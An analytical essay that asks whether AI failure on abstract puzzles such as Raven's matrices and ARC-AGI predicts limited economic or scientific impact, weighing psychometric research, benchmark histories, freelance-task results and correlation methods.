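Raven's matrices, which the British psychologist John C. Raven published in 1938, are the most established of the older puzzles. Each problem is an array of geometric figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from several options.

An invented problem has three rows of three figures. In the top row, the first figure is a circle and a line, the second is a line and a dot, and the third is a circle and a dot. This row fits at least two rules. The third figure could combine the large shape with the dot, or it could contain whatever appears in only one of the first two figures. The middle row shows a square and a dot, then a square and a line, then a dot and a line. Its third figure has no square, so the second rule must be the right one. The bottom row shows a triangle and a dot, then a dot and a line, so the missing figure is a triangle and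 a line.

The two complete rows in a Raven's test puzzle serve the same purpose as the solved examples in an ARC-AGI puzzle, and neither test requires vocabulary or school knowledge. The main difference is that people taking Raven's choose an answer instead of drawing it. Because the designs are similar, the two tests probably draw on much the same ability, although a person could be better at one than the other.

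Psychologists use Raven's matrices to measure fluid reasoning, which Raymond Cattell distinguished from crystallized knowledge, the learned facts and skills that a vocabulary test measures. *More than just 1 g* explains that crystallized abilities also reflect the culture in which a person learned. Mackintosh (1998), in *IQ and Human Intelligence*, cites a survey in which 99% of experts named abstract reasoning as an important element of intelligence. These experts were giving an opinion about what intelligence means, not about how much abstract reasoning a person needs to do something valuable.

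### Rising scores and ageing workers

In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn reported that scores on Raven's matrices and similar tests had risen enormously within a generation in many industrial countries. He argued that if the tests measured the ability behind real achievement, these countries should have seen an obvious surge in discovery and invention, and teachers should have noticed far more brilliant pupils. He saw no sign of this, and concluded that the tests measure a kind of abstract problem-solving with only a weak causal link to intelligence.

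There is no agreed measure of a country's achievements, so Flynn's comparison is loose. Science and technology did advance over those decades, for many reasons. The higher scores may also have come partly from longer schooling and greater familiarity with diagrams and tests, in which case fluid reasoning rose less than the scores did. This would weaken Flynn's evidence against the ability claim, which concerns fluid reasoning. It would strengthen the case against the score claim, because earlier generations would have scored badly without being bad at reasoning.

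Raven's test did not exist during the industrial revolution. But if scores began rising long before Flynn's data begin, most of the people who built the first railways and factories would have scored poorly by modern standards. They still carried out one of the transformations that Karnofsky uses as his yardstick. The inventors among them may have been exceptional reasoners, so the example is stronger evidence about the workforce than about the people who designed the machines.

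Timothy Salthouse, a psychologist who studies ageing, and other researchers have found that fluid reasoning starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold up for decades. If most jobs depended heavily on fluid reasoning, 55-year-old workers should be noticeably worse at them than 30-year-olds.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on what predicts success at work. It gave each relationship as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other. The correlation between age and job performance was −0.01.

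The figure overstates how well older workers perform if those who struggle tend to retire early or move to easier jobs. Older workers may also do well because experience makes up for slower reasoning. Either way, many people evidently perform well after their fluid reasoning has peaked. But they still have much of it, so comparing young and old workers can't show how someone with hardly any would manage.

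### Test scores and job performance

Schmidt and Hunter's best-known figure is a correlation of 0.51 between job performance and general mental ability, which is roughly what IQ tests measure. It comes from an analysis for the US Department of Labor that covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Most of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings.

| Type of job | Correlation with general mental ability |
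|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 |
| Complex technical | 0.56 |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 |

This pattern favours the necessity claim, because mental ability matters most in the work that would contribute most to a transformation through science. The economic value of mental ability is also large. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that a professional or manager whose performance is one standard deviation above average produces 48% more than the average one. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance, someone who scores one standard deviation above average would be expected to produce about 24% more.

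These correlations are much higher than the ones researchers observe, because they include two corrections. One is for errors in supervisors' ratings. The other is for range restriction. A firm that hires only high scorers ends up with employees whose scores are similar, and differences in score then explain little of the difference in their performance. The test might have predicted performance much better among all applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards.

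In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed that the second correction had often been far too large. Researchers had estimated it from studies that tested applicants before hiring, then applied it to every study. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested existing employees, whose employers had seldom used that test to choose them. These employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so the studies need little or no correction. Without it, the correlation for general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

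*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was lower still, at 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. The older studies came largely from manufacturing, and Sackett and colleagues say the correlation may have fallen because employers now care more about teamwork and other things that depend less on mental ability.

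Some psychologists still defend higher figures, pointing out that range restriction can matter even among existing employees if the firm hired very selectively by a method closely related to the test. Sackett and colleagues accept this but think such firms are too rare to change the average. Their argument is convincing for jobs as a whole, but it gives less reason to doubt that ability matters more in complex jobs than in simple ones, since the same large correction had raised the figures for both.

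General mental ability also includes much more than fluid reasoning. In *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) estimated how well narrower abilities predict performance of a job's main tasks. They separated supervisors' ratings from objective measures such as sales.

| Ability | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with objective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.14 | 0.28 |
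| General mental ability | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Processing speed | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Fluid reasoning, the ability closest to abstract puzzle-solving, came last. Nye and colleagues estimated a single average difference between the two kinds of measure, so the gap between the columns is the same in every row and the second column does not independently confirm the first. The estimate for fluid reasoning is also uncertain, and it did not differ significantly from the model's baseline for other narrow abilities. But the order agrees with broader evidence. Across more than 400 studies spanning a century, tests of crystallized knowledge predicted grades, success in training and job performance better than tests of fluid reasoning did.

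This suggests that knowledge matters more than fluid reasoning in most jobs, but people still need fluid reasoning to acquire that knowledge. Schmidt and Hunter report that general mental ability is the best available predictor of how much people learn in training and on the job. Sackett and colleagues agree that it predicts learning very well, though nobody has yet recalculated those correlations with the smaller correction. They also say that ability matters more for the best work a person can do under observation than for ordinary work over months, which depends heavily on effort.

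### What a correlation says about necessity

With a correlation of 0.3 or even 0.5 between scores and performance, many people with low scores would still do good work, so a high score isn't strictly necessary. The next table shows how many of every 100 low scorers would perform above the average for their job, assuming that scores and performance are normally distributed and linearly related.

| Correlation | Of 100 people with below-average scores | Of 100 in the lowest fifth | Of 100 in the lowest tenth |
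|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 39 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 33 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 22 | 16 |

Even if the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.5, close to Schmidt and Hunter's figure, about one in six people from the lowest tenth of scorers would do better than the average worker. At 0.2, roughly the latest estimate, more than a third would. Some of these people had a bad day when they took the test, and their ability is higher than their score. They show that people can do good work without a good score, but not that people can do it without the ability.

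The relationship matters more among the best performers. On the same assumptions, about one in five of the top 1% would have a below-average score if the correlation were 0.3, but only about one in 15 if it were 0.5. If scientific progress depends on a small number of outstanding people, most of them will be good at abstract reasoning. A few would still be below average if the bell curves hold that far from the middle, but few studies are large enough to check whether they do.

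However, no correlation of this kind can rule out a minimum requirement. Among airline pilots, eyesight may have almost no correlation with flying skill because every pilot sees well enough to fly, but that doesn't mean blind people could fly airliners. Similarly, the studies of job performance include only people who could get and keep a job, and nearly all of them can work out a simple new rule. The studies are good evidence that workers don't need above-average fluid reasoning, but they provide very little evidence about how a worker with none would perform.

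### Experts at the racetrack

A single person who does difficult work despite poor abstract reasoning would be a more direct counterexample than a correlation, which describes an average. The best-known candidates are the regular racegoers in *A Day at the Races*, a 1986 study by the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker. Ceci and Liker describe them as using extremely complex reasoning to pick winners, although some had low IQ scores. Such experts weigh many factors at once, and the importance of one can depend on another. For instance, a slow time in the last race might matter much less if the track was wet.

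Ceci and Liker concluded that IQ had little to do with this skill. The psychologists Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry argued in a 1988 comment that the data did not support this conclusion. Studies of rare experts have to be small, and small studies easily miss a moderate relationship. With 30 participants, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach statistical significance about two times in three. The study is therefore better evidence that some people with low IQ scores can reason in complex ways than that IQ makes no difference.

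Neuroscience News' *Men With Higher IQ More Likely to Bet on Horse Racing* describes a much larger analysis, of 15,488 male bettors who had taken IQ tests as military conscripts. Men with higher IQs spent more on betting and chose more complex bets, mainly because of their numerical ability. This doesn't contradict the finding about experts, because choosing a complex bet doesn't mean winning it.

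A follow-up to the racetrack study is more useful for judging necessity. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report in *A day at the stock market* that such expertise did not carry over to unfamiliar situations until somebody pointed out how they resembled familiar ones, as Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence would predict. People who reject the necessity claim can reply that the experts needed only a hint. In a firm where a few people deal with new situations, someone could give such hints to many machines.

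### Patients with frontal-lobe damage

Some people with frontal lobe damage suddenly lose fluid reasoning but keep most of their knowledge, which is closer to the case that matters for AI. These patients long puzzled psychologists because they could struggle to manage their lives while their IQ remained high. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* describes an accountant, known as EVR, who had parts of both frontal lobes surgically removed. His IQ was still above 130, but he could no longer do his job properly, and even fairly simple everyday tasks took him hours.

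*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) reports a similar problem in three patients who did well on intelligence tests. They had 15 to 30 minutes for several simple but open-ended tasks and had to decide how to divide the time. All three had severe difficulty, typically spending too long on individual tasks.

Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, offered an explanation for the high IQs. The Wechsler scale, the most popular IQ test in clinics, tests vocabulary and other knowledge that patients acquired before their injury. Duncan and his colleagues found patients with still-superior Wechsler IQs who scored 20 to 60 points lower on tests of fluid reasoning. A 40-point gap can put someone in the top 3% on one test and the bottom quarter on the other.

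Together, these cases seem to support the ability claim, because the patients still had their knowledge but could not run a working life. If the loss of fluid reasoning was the cause, an AI with enormous knowledge but little fluid reasoning might fail in the same way. But the argument works only if frontal damage reliably reduces fluid reasoning and that reduction is what disrupts daily life.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Duncan's comparison involved only three frontal patients and five others, but Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on a set of Raven's matrices in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022). Patients with frontal damage did worse than both healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, and those two groups did equally well. The effect was larger for damage on the right side.

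*Is the Prefrontal Cortex Important For Fluid Intelligence?* (2008) reports a conflicting result. On a matrix test from the newer Wechsler scale, 80 patients with damage at the front of the frontal lobes did no worse than 80 patients with damage outside them. The paper raises the possibility that this test is a poor measure of fluid reasoning. Cipolotti and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they used a better-established test and more patients.

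The second step is weaker. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues tested whether the loss of fluid reasoning could explain the other problems of patients with frontal lobe lesions. They compared these patients with healthy people with the same fluid-reasoning scores. If the patients still did worse on another task, something besides fluid reasoning had to be responsible.

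In one task, people had to work out by trial and error whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then find the new rule whenever it changed. Patients with frontal lobe damage made more errors, but the difference disappeared when Roca and colleagues controlled for fluid reasoning. This is good evidence that fluid reasoning matters for discovering rules, as ARC-AGI's designers would expect.

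Fluid reasoning did not, however, fully explain the frontal patients' difficulties with two other tasks. One was modelled on office work in a hotel, and patients had to start several jobs in a limited time. The three patients in the 1991 study had great trouble with this kind of open-ended work. The other task was to recognise when somebody had made a tactless remark. Difficulties with both tasks seemed to go with damage near the front of the right frontal lobe, but this location is tentative because only 21 patients took part in this stage of the research.

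Managing a working life therefore seems to require more than fluid reasoning, such as keeping track of several goals and knowing when to stop. Sutskever's example of the man who could solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks suggests the same. The frontal patients show that people can know a great deal and still have very poor practical competence, but not that poor puzzle-solving is the reason.

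### How people and models acquire knowledge

In people, crystallized knowledge comes largely from earlier reasoning. An accountant who knows the tax code had to make sense of each part when it was new to her. People who reason well about new problems therefore tend to know more, and Nye and colleagues put the correlation between fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge at about 0.5. When a knowledgeable person does badly on Raven's matrices, age or injury may have reduced the reasoning ability that once helped them acquire that knowledge.

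Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so wide knowledge is much weaker evidence of fluid reasoning in a model than in a person. Weak fluid reasoning limits how much a person can learn, but a developer can add to a model's knowledge by training it on more data.

This difference supports critics of the necessity claim in one respect. The human evidence suggests that once people have learned a job, doing it depends more on knowledge than on fluid reasoning. If a model can get the same knowledge in another way, it may do much of the same work. An experienced 60-year-old worker is a reasonable analogy for such a model, since both rely on what they have already learned to solve familiar kinds of problems.

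But the older worker can still handle a new form or a change in the rules, and employers take that for granted. An employer may give a new clerk two examples and expect him to work out the rest. Almost every clerk can do this, so it hardly shows up in correlations with performance. The average person solves about half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whereas o3 solved 3%. No large group of workers has ever been so weak at new problems, so a century of data on people cannot show how well a workforce of such models would do.

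In humans, the evidence that mental ability is valuable is strongest for learning a job, which is also where people and models differ most. Developers can replace much of a person's learning with training data when a job has decades of good records, but not when the job is new.

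## Whether failure on the puzzles predicts limited impact

A model's failure on abstract puzzles can support two forecasts. The first is that people will find only limited uses for the model. The second is that later models built with the same approach will also fail, and progress will stall. GPT-5, for example, scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2025. The first forecast can be checked against what GPT-5 could do for its users, and the second against what its successors could do.

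For transformative AI, the forecast that progress will stall matters more than the limits of 2025 models. Hardly anyone expects those models to transform the economy, so knowing their limits is of little use if their successors overcome them within a year.

### ARC Prize's case for predictive power

*On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced the puzzles as a way to measure intelligence, but ARC Prize now says they also have predictive power. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this claim with the field's history. From 2019 to 2024, companies improved language models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. Scores on other benchmarks kept rising, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low. According to ARC Prize, this was because a base model, which answers without first working through the problem, can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. In late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning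 models o1 and o3 scored much higher. According to the paper, no other benchmark at the time identified this change so precisely. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex then became commercially successful while scores on ARC-AGI-2 were rising.

As late as March 2026, the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, despite years of additional training data. The foundation was right that this failure was a sign of something missing from this way of building models, and what was missing turned out to be valuable well beyond the puzzles.

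But this is a single turning point, described in hindsight, and other rises in the scores led to nothing similar. In 2020, the winner of the first ARC-AGI competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering. Neither method led to coding agents. A forecaster therefore needs to know what kind of system produced a score as well as how high the score was.

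The two grid tests also gave conflicting signals in mid-2025. Reasoning models had just done well on ARC-AGI-1, which suggested that they would soon be very useful. Most of them scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best that summer, Grok 4, reached only about 16%, which suggested that they still adapted poorly to anything new. Programmers were already paying for Claude Opus 4, which scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's revenue was growing several-fold a year. ARC-AGI-1 better predicted demand for coding agents, but nobody could have known in advance which test to trust.

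### ARC-AGI-2 from 10% to 85% in eight months

Low scores on ARC-AGI-2 in summer 2025 did not predict a stall in language models' progress. GPT-5 scored 9.9% that summer. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% in November, GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% in December, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 69.2% in February 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 85% in April.

Chollet's side was right if the approach means training ever larger base models, which did stall on ARC-AGI-1, but wrong if it means language models in general, including those that companies train to reason. The broader description is more useful for forecasting AI's effects, because companies add whatever improves their products rather than keep to a method that has stopped working. A famous test that exposes a weakness also gives them an incentive to fix it. ARC Prize wants this to happen. In its December 2025 review, it wrote that the most useful benchmarks come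 from teams that want to drive progress, and it described its own method as revising the tests whenever AI catches up.

The foundation did not forecast a stall on the grid puzzles either. In the same review, it said that accuracy on them was by then mainly an engineering problem, but that solving them efficiently still required new science and ideas. The first judgement proved right within five months. The second is harder to assess, but the cost fell quickly, and any new ideas this required came within eight months. In December 2025, Poetiq's loop scored 54% at about $31 per task. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this Chinese model scored 61.4% in July 2026 at $0.04 per task, which is almost 800 times cheaper.

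Some of the improvement on the grid puzzles may come from training on similar puzzles, as the foundation suspects. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests for this, because its format was new in 2026 and its private games are deliberately different from the public ones. The best score under ARC Prize's minimal interface rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. That increase is too large to attribute to the memory features that raised scores under the other test condition.

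A very low score at launch also results partly from how the foundation designs its tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the benchmark as AI improves. The designers look for tasks that people can do and leading models can't, so a launch score near zero shows that they found some, but it is little help in predicting how long models will keep failing. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI models for about five years. Leading models took 13 months to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to nearly reach full marks on ARC-AGI-3 with their memory features switched on.

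### Whole jobs for freelancers

Puzzle scores could rise without a matching rise in useful work, so the forecast of a stall should also be tested outside the puzzles. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. Evaluators compare the agent's finished work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good.

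Suppose a client wanted a 30-second animated advertisement for a kettle. An agent that produced a good animation with the wrong logo would probably fail the project, and it would get no credit for the parts it got right. The index is therefore a demanding test of whether AI can replace a professional on a complete job, but it is weak evidence of whether AI can help one. An animator might use the agent's draft and fix the logo in ten minutes.

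In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so progress on this kind of work had not stalled either.

The index gives some support to the necessity claim as a forecast about individual models. When leading models failed most of ARC-AGI-2, they also failed nearly all of the freelance projects. They brought in billions of dollars as assistants but could seldom take over a whole job. Someone who predicted in mid-2025 that models with such low scores would be of limited use was right about replacing freelancers but wrong about helping programmers.

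The order of events also fits the necessity claim. Models mastered the puzzles while their freelance scores were still low. GPT-6 Astra got nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory features but succeeded on only about one freelance project in five. This pattern would occur if the ability behind the puzzles were necessary for such work but far from sufficient. It would also occur if models were improving at everything and the puzzles were easier. A freelance project can also fail for reasons unrelated to working out a new rule, such as a video file that won't open.

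Puzzle scores near the top of the scale no longer help to distinguish models. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, although both models' best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were above 97%. With the minimal interface, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which matches their order on the freelance projects, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

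### "Science fiction" in December 2025

Most forecasts based on the puzzles are too vague to check, but ARC Prize made a dated one. In its December 2025 review, ARC Prize wrote that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. The next autumn, AI systems produced proofs of two of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

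The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that the equations give infinite speeds after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI checked the proof in the programming language Lean. The blowup involves a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours.

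The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a proof with Claude in November 2026.

Neither result came from a model known to fail the puzzles. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used an unreleased model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. That model has no known puzzle score, but GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal, who describes the Riemann proof, does not say which version of Claude Alpöge used, so its score can't be checked. The proofs are therefore not counterexamples to the claim that AI must be able to solve puzzles before it can do transformative science, though they do bear on the separate forecast that AI was nowhere near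 major innovation.

The forecast was about efficiency and paradigm-shifting innovation, and the proofs don't clearly show either. *ARC-AGI-3* counts data, time, computing power and risk among the resources that an intelligent system should save. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. The search was hardly efficient, even though it finished very quickly. A paradigm shift normally changes a field's basic assumptions or the questions its researchers ask, but both proofs answered questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely. Proofs of old problems sometimes contain methods that change a field, though mathematicians can take years to find out whether a particular proof does.

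It is also disputed who came up with the ideas in the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied some of the ideas, and the agents mainly carried them through.

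So the forecast still holds if read strictly. But it had no deadline and no test for what counts as paradigm-shifting, so it is almost impossible to refute. Many readers in December 2025 would have taken "science fiction" to mean that nothing like a solution to a Millennium Prize problem was likely within nine months. The same review also predicted a steady run of exciting results over the next one to two years, including new scientific knowledge in fields that training data cover well. Mathematics is one of those fields, so the review came closer to predicting this kind of result than its "science fiction" line suggests.

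### ARC Prize's reply

The foundation discussed both proofs when it announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal paraphrased the team as saying that leading AI had shown it could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had formalised them. Formalising a problem means stating it precisely enough for a computer to check a proposed solution.

The foundation's reply is consistent with its position before the proofs appeared. It had already said that AI can automate work when it has enough knowledge and an exact way to check the results, and mathematics with Lean offers both.

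The word "exhaustively" is harder to accept. If a proof has 100 steps and each step offers only ten sensible choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, far more than any number of agents could try. The checker could only confirm when the agents had succeeded, so to find a long proof in 88 hours, they must have been very good at judging which steps were promising, or they must have begun with a good idea of where to look.

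The reply is also compatible with AI having a large impact. If AI can solve hard problems once people have formalised them, its economic effect depends on how many valuable problems people can formalise and how quickly. Engineers already state many requirements exactly, such as the load a bridge must bear. Other problems are hard to formalise because people don't agree on what a good answer would be. AI could have very large effects by solving the problems people can formalise, even if it remained incapable of a paradigm shift.

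Faisal adds that, according to the organisers, the proofs relied on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. This suggests that the benchmark has predictive power, and the timing supports that, because GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score became public only days before the Navier–Stokes proof. However, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the cycle double cover proof while scoring only 7.8% on the games under the official harness, which is some evidence against the benchmark's predictive power.

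### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

ARC Prize now wants to test for abilities it thinks AI still lacks. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI).

There is some independent evidence of such a gap. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. AI research has plenty of written knowledge and many results that a computer can measure, so if models still can't automate it, the foundation's two conditions may not be sufficient. Early results from one test can't settle that, and Owen's answer may change with the next generation of models.

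Invention is difficult to test. If the designers of an invention task already know the right answer, as they do for a grid puzzle, the task measures whether a model can rediscover somebody else's idea. To reward an idea that nobody foresaw, they need either human judges, who are slow and may disagree, or an automatic score. AlphaEvolve's evaluator was automatic, and it could give a higher score to a better algorithm that no person had thought of. But a task with an automatic score is a formalised problem. If a model did well on it, ARC Prize would have to explain why this was invention when the Navier–Stokes proof was not.

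ARC Prize's review quotes Chollet's remark from December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. But most people seldom invent anything new to the world, so a test of that kind of invention would be hard for them too. If ARC-AGI-4 requires only small inventions, such as a new use for an unfamiliar tool in a game, ordinary people may do well, but the results will be weaker evidence of whether AI can produce paradigm shifts in science. Failure would also have quite different implications for a model's economic effects in the two cases. A model that failed at rare scientific invention might still be able to do most existing jobs, since few of them require it.

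### Why correlations with impact mislead

Over the past two years, models have become better at puzzles and more useful at work. Nearly every ability has improved over the same period, because each generation of models has had more computing power, better data and better training. The joint improvement therefore does not show that the puzzles measure what makes a model useful, just as shoe size and reading ability rise together in schoolchildren because both increase with age. A better test would compare models of the same generation, as one would compare children of the same age.

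The equivalent for AI is to compare models of the same general ability. Statisticians can estimate the result of such a comparison with a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two measures after they allow for a third. If P stands for puzzle scores, I for impact and G for general ability, and r is the ordinary correlation between two of them, then:

partial correlation of P and I = (r_PI − r_PG × r_IG) ÷ √[(1 − r_PG²) × (1 − r_IG²)]

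Suppose, using invented numbers, that puzzle scores correlate at 0.80 with impact and at 0.90 with general ability, and that impact correlates at 0.85 with general ability. The partial correlation between puzzle scores and impact, holding general ability fixed, is then (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.15. Among models of equal general ability, puzzle scores would explain only about 2% of the differences in impact, even though the original correlation of 0.80 looks like strong evidence that puzzle-solving matters.

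The partial correlation is also very sensitive to small errors. It would be 0.37 if the correlation between puzzles and impact were 0.85 instead of 0.80, and slightly negative if that correlation were 0.75. With 20 models, an estimate of 0.15 would be compatible with true values from about −0.3 to almost 0.6, and it would take roughly 170 models to distinguish it from zero. There are not that many leading models, and those from the same company are too similar to count as independent cases.

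Puzzle scores and general ability do overlap. The table compares nine models' ARC-AGI-2 scores with their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Eight of the ARC-AGI-2 scores appear earlier, and the 11.8% for Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from ARC Prize.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
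| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.1 | 8.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 6.5% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.1 | about 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.4 | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 85% |

Across these nine models, the correlation between the two columns of scores is about 0.92. The sample is small and not random, and the two organisations did not always test a model at the same reasoning setting. Still, the 0.90 in the invented example seems realistic. Nobody can complete the calculation with real numbers, because it also requires a measure of each model's impact, and companies report revenue only for the whole firm.

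Even a reliable partial correlation would not show whether puzzle-solving is necessary. General ability may itself depend on fluid reasoning, so controlling for it could remove part of the effect being measured. The same would happen if the index of general ability included puzzle scores. A correlation could also miss a minimum requirement, as with the airline pilots' eyesight.

### Models of similar ability with different puzzle scores

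A more direct approach is to compare the usefulness of pairs of models that are about equally capable overall but have very different puzzle scores. There are some candidates in the middle of the table, where the five models from o3 to GPT-5 are within three points of each other on Epoch AI's index but range from 6.5% to 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seemed especially promising for this purpose because some of them did well on coding tests but badly on the puzzles. One of these, Kimi K2.5, comes within 1.2 points of Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, on Epoch AI's index, and their margins of error overlap almost completely (145.5 to 154.7 for Kimi K2.5 and 146.6 to 155.9 for Claude Opus 4.5). But Claude Opus 4.5 solved about three times as many puzzles. If the puzzles measure something important that general benchmarks don't, Claude Opus 4.5 should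 be noticeably better at real work, especially unfamiliar work.

Other open-weight models are less suitable as low scorers. Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, and its successor, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7%. DeepSeek V4 Flash can't serve as a low scorer at all, because it scored 61.4%, better than the average person, and 46% even at its lowest reasoning setting. Open-weight models that are capable in other ways but fail most of ARC-AGI-2 may have been common only briefly.

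Evidence from realistic work is scarce and hard to compare with the puzzle scores. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests AI agents on work from different occupations, including tax. On the tax tasks, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 scored 21.4%, almost level with the 22% of OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 13.4%, ahead of Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.3%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.9%. Only some of the Chinese developers' models, then, kept up with American ones on this practical work. But most of these models are later than those in the table, so their tax results can't be compared with its puzzle scores model by model. Surge AI also has an interest in tests that reveal weaknesses, because it sells training data to AI companies.

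Even if Kimi K2.5 proved less useful than Claude Opus 4.5, poor fluid reasoning would be only one possible explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found in April that open-weight models lagged far behind on a combined measure of what a model knows and how often it makes things up. Kimi K2.6, the next version of Moonshot's model, scored 6 on this measure, compared with 20 for GPT-5.5 and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7. However well a model could reason, an accountant would find it less useful if they had to check whether it had made up each figure.

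Popularity is an equally poor guide to how well a model copes with unfamiliar problems, because buyers can choose models for other reasons. Artificial Analysis counted 9 open-weight models among the 13 that offered the most intelligence for their price. A company might choose one of these because it is cheap or can run on the company's own computers, and a bank might avoid it because of where its developer is based.

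The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 avoids some of these difficulties, since both are closed models from American companies and their index scores differ by only 0.4. Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost four times as many puzzles as GPT-5. But Anthropic's revenue grew no faster after it released the model than before. That revenue also came from several models and a successful coding tool, so it can't show which model was more useful.

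Too little data exists to say whether puzzle scores predict usefulness among models of equal general ability. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same freelance projects with the same harness, and having evaluators judge the results without knowing which model did the work. They would need to sort the projects into familiar and unfamiliar kinds beforehand, because the necessity claim predicts a difference mainly on the unfamiliar ones. They would also need many more than three models, and older ones, since the newest models all score too close to 100% on ARC-AGI-2 to compare.
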